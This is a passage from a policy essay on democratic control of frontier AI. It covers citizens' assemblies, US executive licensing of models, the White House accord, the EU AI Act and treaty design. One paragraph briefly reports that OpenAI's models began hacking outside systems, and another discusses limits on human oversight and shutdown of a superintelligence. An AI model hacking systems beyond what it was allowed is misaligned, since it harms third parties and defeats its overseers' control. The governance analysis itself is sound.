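*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) makes a more ambitious case. Several heads of AI companies said in September 2026 that the industry should slow down, but each company fears that its competitors would carry on, and Washington and Beijing fear the same of each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters catch a stag that feeds them for days if they all keep to their posts, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the others go hungry.

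Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare is worth 4. A hunter should stay if the chance that all the others stay is above 40%. With one partner who is 90% reliable, staying is better. With nine such partners, the chance that all of them stay is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and the hunter should go after the hare. Nobody wants to cheat, so the hunters need information about one another more than punishments.

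Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown needs verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators that AI companies bring in to apply limits the companies define would not convince a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both companies and governments.

Whether this would be enough depends on what the countries want. In the earlier example of two states facing a shared risk, the game is a stag hunt when each side loses between 4 and 6 points by holding back. If they would lose more than that, each would prefer to race even if it knew the other was holding back, and no witness could change that. The assembly would also depend on inspectors, since 1,000 randomly chosen people can't tell what is running in a data centre. It might do most good by deciding in public which limits the inspectors apply and by hearing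 their reports.

Members from China would be in a difficult position too. The Chinese government could influence who took part or punish members when they came home, and the American government could then dismiss the result. An assembly that all sides trusted would need to protect its members from their own governments.

### Who would authorise, bind and remove them

Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, provide a useful standard for comparing the two ideas. They distinguish between access to political power, which requires that the people affected have an equal say, and the exercise of power, which requires effective, transparent decisions for which someone is accountable. They also argue that the kind of body issuing the rules and the source of its authority matter. For example, Google and the EU have both declared that AI should not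 reinforce biases, but only the EU can claim a mandate from voters to make that law.

| | Joint AGI project | Global citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Who would authorise it | Nine governments, and presumably their parliaments | The UN as convener, after consultations run by AI companies |
| Whom it would bind | Its members, and outsiders through the threat of losing trade | Nobody in law |
| Who could remove the people in charge | Voters in each member country, but only their own representative | Nobody, though it would break up when its work was done |

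The project would have ample power to carry out its decisions, but most of the world would have no say in them. The assembly would give people everywhere an equal chance of a seat but could not enforce anything. Landemore compares its constitution for AI to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite against those who violate it. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to chips and joint safety research. But many governments routinely violate the Declaration, and a norm that takes decades to gain force would come late if AGI arrived within a few years.

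Giving the assembly binding power would raise a different problem, because voters could not remove it. People who disliked its decisions could not campaign for other members. Follesdal and Hix made a similar complaint about the EU. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises the debate for centring on deliberation and random selection, and argues for a view of politics in which publics organise and fight over what they want. This view is closer to Rodrik's definition of mass politics. Unions, parties and protest movements can keep pressing a government for years after an assembly has disbanded.

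The two bodies could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Member governments could agree, for example, that the project needs a global assembly's approval before it changes its AI's constitution or extends its interim terms. Outsiders would gain a veto over the most important decisions, and the assembly would not have to run anything. The UN could probably convene it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI is trying to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into this kind of process. But the United States would have to accept the veto, and Forethought designed its plan around the terms it thinks Washington might accept.

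#### When voters cannot judge the decision

A power to remove officials is useful only if people can tell how well the officials are doing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government rest on the unstated assumption that rulers and citizens think in broadly similar ways. To examine a case where that assumption fails, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited public role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. The AI tries to do its job, and people must regularly renew its mandate and have a legal right to override it.

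Rost applies six tests to this arrangement: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct or shut down the AI, whether it dominates them, whether it stays within its role, and whether society could cope if it failed. A central bank passes such tests reasonably well. Even if it explains itself badly, legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. The checks on a superintelligence would all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work, so they would tend to fail together.

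Rost thinks better institutions could probably keep the AI within its role and limit the damage from a failure, but sees no such solution to two other problems. If no human mind could follow the AI's reasons for a decision, citizens could not assess those reasons, even with full access to its workings. Citizens would also be subject to a power that could interfere in their lives at will. On a view Rost takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, this would make them unfree even if the power always treated them well.

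Rost's argument about reasons is probably too strong. A person can check a mathematical proof line by line even if they could never have found it, so an AI might be much cleverer than its overseers and still give reasons they can test. That works less well in politics, where the question is often whether a policy will turn out well in ten years. Rost also assumes a single AI, but accepts that several systems checking one another might change the result.

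Under Forethought's plan people would stay in charge, but the same difficulty could arise. Forethought favors interim terms partly because it expects governments to design a better permanent arrangement with the help of AGI and superintelligence. Ministers would then be taking advice on whether their own project should keep its power from a system that the project controls, and they might not be able to evaluate that advice. They could reduce the risk by settling some of the permanent terms before AGI exists, such as a lower cap on the American share. Intelsat's members settled some permanent terms early in their 1964 agreement, which required that members' investments be protected and that every member have a say in general policy. They left the American share to later talks.

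Pettit's idea of freedom applies to the people outside the project even if no AI ever governs anyone. Nine governments that controlled a superintelligence could interfere in Nigeria whenever they wanted, and even if they promised not to, Nigerians would depend on their goodwill. Nigerians would be more secure if their government held one of the switches that shut down the project's data centres, but under Forethought's plan only the founders would hold them.

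## AI rules without a binding world treaty, 2025 to December 2026

No government has signed a treaty that caps AI training, and nobody has started a joint AGI project. Governments have made their own rules for frontier AI and consulted one another, much as they did on economic policy under Bretton Woods. This should be the easiest arrangement for voters to control, because they can change their country's policy without other countries' agreement. But in 2026, American voters, whose country produces most frontier models, often could not find out what their government's policy was.

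The Trump administration opposed both international and domestic regulation of AI in 2025. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. California enacted the first binding American rules written for frontier developers. Its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for such companies. But anyone can read the law, judges can interpret it, and the state legislature can amend it by an ordinary vote.

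### American control without a statute

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can hack computers. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom they select together with the government. The scheme is voluntary, and under its terms the order creates no licensing requirement.

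The legal scholar J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order does not define trusted partners or limit how long they may have a model to themselves. The 30-day check comes before release to these partners, not before public release as newspapers described, and a model might never be released more widely. A compulsory permit system would have needed an act of Congress, and the order cited none. Heath thought the leading companies would volunteer anyway, because a partnership with the government could protect them from competitors.

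Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a compulsory order barring foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order rested on export controls, which normally restrict sales of weapons and advanced technology abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American use of export controls for such a purpose. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the danger. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026).

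Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the risk. But the government had not published its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders could not check either side's account. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

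At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress, sets out these events and concludes that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached the same conclusion in June.

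There are only two cases, and OpenAI might have agreed to a delay anyway. But the label seems fair, because OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best products overnight, which makes it hard to treat a government request as optional.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

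#### Democratic control or executive discretion?

One could call all of this democratic control, because Americans elected Trump, Trump appointed the officials, and voters can choose a different president in 2028. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and somebody had to be able to act within hours. Conner partly agrees, accepting that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

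But voters can only judge decisions they know about. Dahl's complaint about nuclear weapons applies here almost unchanged, since specialists in an intelligence agency apply a classified test and the public does not learn the results. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Without the letter, nobody outside can tell whether the export ban averted an attack or punished an opponent. Conner imagines the government choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner just before an election and refusing the Democratic one. Nothing suggests that this happened, but no public rule would prevent it.

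Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the hacking test could help attackers. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the test classified but publishing a rough screen based on compute or capability, so that developers would at least know whether the government was reviewing their model. Conner would let a president block a model temporarily if the government disclosed the decision, courts could review it and perhaps Congress could overturn it. Reforms like these would give voters and judges much more control without requiring any other country's agreement.

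### The accord, Congress and the midterms

On 29 September the White House added another voluntary arrangement. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for AI. The terms call for each company to monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord, which creates no legal duties, "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

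The companies and the president made the accord, each company enforces it on itself, and a company could leave by ignoring it. Outside audits may still help, since an auditor can notice problems that staff miss. But companies do not always act on warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff had seen the problem but lacked the power to overrule their managers. An independent board committee might have that power. But the board also answers to investors, so a regulator that could issue fines would be a more reliable check.

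Congress had little part in any of this. Earlier in September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared beside Trump and the executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). In October, Trump assigned AI to a new "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'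 led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

Several bills would move some of this power to Congress or into public rules. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests of frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Conner regards the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts.

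On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they will take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few races, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If the new Congress has enough votes, it can replace the secret framework with a public law without Beijing's consent, which is a clear advantage of national control over the treaty drafts.

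### Users abroad and AI sovereignty

Foreign users had no part in the June decision and no vote in November. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test the model's safeguards before its launch, yet the ban's wording covered the institute's foreign staff. Conner lists as an open question whether the secret framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. Loose coordination depends on such sharing. If allied testers can lose access to American models at any moment, their governments have to rely on what Washington chooses to tell them.

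Reddy observed that the US government had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models within weeks of calling its scheme voluntary. The observation appeared in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an issue of a newsletter on technology policy from an Indian perspective. The episode intensified a debate about AI sovereignty, a country's ability to obtain and run AI on its own terms.

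Some governments want to build their own models. Switzerland's public universities released one called Apertus in September 2025, with its training data and methods open to inspection. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common approximation for pre-training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6 × 10²⁴. Apertus was well behind the best American and Chinese models when it came out, but its training would still have broken the MIRI draft's cap about six times over. A country that wants both a strict global cap and a national model of this kind would have to give up one of them, or wait for better methods that the same draft would forbid people to look for.

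Downloading an open-weight model is much cheaper, and many of the best are Chinese. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a company loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. Neither Washington nor Beijing can therefore switch off a copy on a Kenyan server. But Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models often follow the official line on subjects such as Taiwan. If someone notices this, a user can retrain the model to remove some of it. The company may also stop publishing its newer models, and running the old ones still takes chips that other countries make.

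Both strategies protect a country against losing access, but not against a disaster caused by someone else's model. In the earlier example of two states racing, the risk stays at 12% however many other countries run their own chatbots, and it might rise if some of them caught up and joined the race. A government can therefore gain effective sovereignty in its hospitals and ministries and still have no influence over the danger that a treaty would address. Brazil or Indonesia would not get a seat in any future negotiation by spending money on a national model unless the model was good enough to worry the leading countries.

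### Rules that cross borders

The EU's AI Act is the most developed binding law on AI that covers more than one country. The European Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that make general-purpose models. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its maker normally has to test it for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold, but the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments can block the change, normally within three months. This is a good design for a number that goes out of date, because specialists can update it quickly while elected politicians can still stop them, and no single country has a veto.

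The EU also revised the Act itself in 2026. Most of the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were not ready, and Parliament and the governments agreed. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and moved the start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as *The National Law Review* reported.

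The EU took only about eight months to make this change, which goes against Follesdal and Hix's argument that EU laws are hard to undo. Elected bodies made the change, but companies had lobbied hard for it, and voters who wanted the protections on time had to wait. The delay applied to rules on hiring software, the sort of problem that Rodrik would leave to each country. The duties on makers of the largest models, where the case for common rules is strongest, had already begun.

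The Council of Europe, a body of 46 countries separate from the EU and best known for its human rights court, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. The United States signed under President Biden but would have to ratify the convention to become a party. Governments that ratify must keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly or address the risks in some other way. The convention does not cover national defence, it exempts activities that protect national security, and a party can leave on about three months' notice. These limits leave parliaments with most of their power, but they also mean the convention could not stop a dangerous training run.

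The UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve as individuals and will summarise research each year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. The panel cannot tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses. It could help where countries mainly need information they all trust. But it has no right to inspect data centres and, given the US vote, will find it hard to persuade Washington.

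National bodies have moved slowly too, which is a drawback of commitments that each government carries out when it likes. Germany signed a statement in Seoul in May 2024 on cooperation between AI safety institutes, but decided to found its own institute only in June 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the institute's remit was still unsettled because the decision referred mainly to cybersecurity.

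In September 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told the UN General Assembly that rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The same week, the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented an appeal there for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left in the year, governments have not done so.

Governments have made some progress on weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, those meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, *The Science Diplomat* reported. Experts have two years to draft a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

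The forum in Geneva works by consensus, so any country can block the result. For that reason it failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, and willing governments negotiated a ban elsewhere the next year, without the United States, Russia or China. The mine ban also shows that voters can take their country out of a treaty when leaving is easy. Members can withdraw on six months' notice, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to do so after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by a large majority. Democratic control worked as it should, but the treaty lost members on Russia's border, where mines were most likely to matter.

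### What to negotiate, and when

People who find this record inadequate disagree about what should come next. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, a plan he co-wrote in 2024, would have governments prevent its development for twenty years, starting with national laws and then building international institutions to maintain the ban. ControlAI has concentrated on elected politicians, and by the end of 2025 more than a hundred British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules. In the United States, a movement called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In these campaigns, organised citizens are pressing for a treaty, which complicates the idea that treaties and mass politics conflict. The conflict would come later, if most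 voters changed their minds.

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that warnings from the heads of AI companies warrant urgent international legal efforts. Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. In the United States, the legal form of an agreement would determine how much say Congress had and how easily the next president could withdraw from it.

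| Form of agreement | Who must approve it | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | Probably alone, after the notice the treaty requires |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority of each house | Lawyers disagree, but Congress would have to repeal any law that carries it out |
| Executive agreement | The president | Alone, after any notice it requires |
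| Political commitment | The president | Alone, at once |

The Paris climate agreement shows the weakness of relying on presidents to make international commitments. Obama joined it in 2016 without a Senate vote, Trump left in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. Other countries learned that an American promise might last only four years, which would probably be too short for China to rely on an American commitment to limit AI training.

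Congress could make an international commitment on AI harder to abandon. In 2023 it passed a law that bars the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has ruled on whether the law is constitutional. A similar provision for AI would move the decision to leave from the president to a legislature that debates in public. This would make the commitment more credible and arguably more democratic, but it would also make it harder for a new majority to withdraw.

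In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposes starting with domestic rather than international governance. The government would authorise private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers, and could withdraw that authority from organisations that did the job badly. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models.

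Private certifiers might keep up with the technology better than a government department would, but they would compete for business from the companies they judge. Credit rating agencies did the same before 2008, when they gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. Protection from lawsuits would also take some cases away from juries, one of the few places where ordinary citizens decide such matters. The White House accord resembles the private half of Ball's plan. Each company brings in its own outside auditor, but no public body authorises the auditors or can disqualify one.

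A more basic objection is that certification at home does not restrain developers in other countries. Ball's sequence, which starts with national law, is still hard to avoid, because a government cannot promise other countries that its companies will obey a limit unless it has a law to make them. Miotti's plan also starts with national laws. He and Ball disagree mainly about whether those laws should prohibit the most powerful systems or certify the companies that build them.

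Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, doubts the value of treaties made in advance, with good reason. Governments that negotiate today have to guess which systems will be dangerous, how much compute those systems will need and which countries will be able to build them. Some supporters of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations already think it is too high. A treaty that fixed the wrong number would use up political goodwill, and its members might defend it long after it stopped making sense.

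The agreements on the ozone layer show a way around part of this problem. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised little more than to cooperate on research. That spring British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set actual limits. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. In practice, members have always acted by consensus. A member that objects can give a year's notice to leave once it has been bound for four years.

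An AI agreement could be built in stages, as the ozone treaties were, starting with shared tests and incident reports and leaving any cap to a later protocol that each parliament would vote on. By then, voters would know more about what they were accepting. But the ozone layer thinned over many years, and scientists could measure it. If a dangerous AI system arrived within a year or two, parliaments would not yet have a protocol to vote on, which is why Miotti wants the prohibition first.
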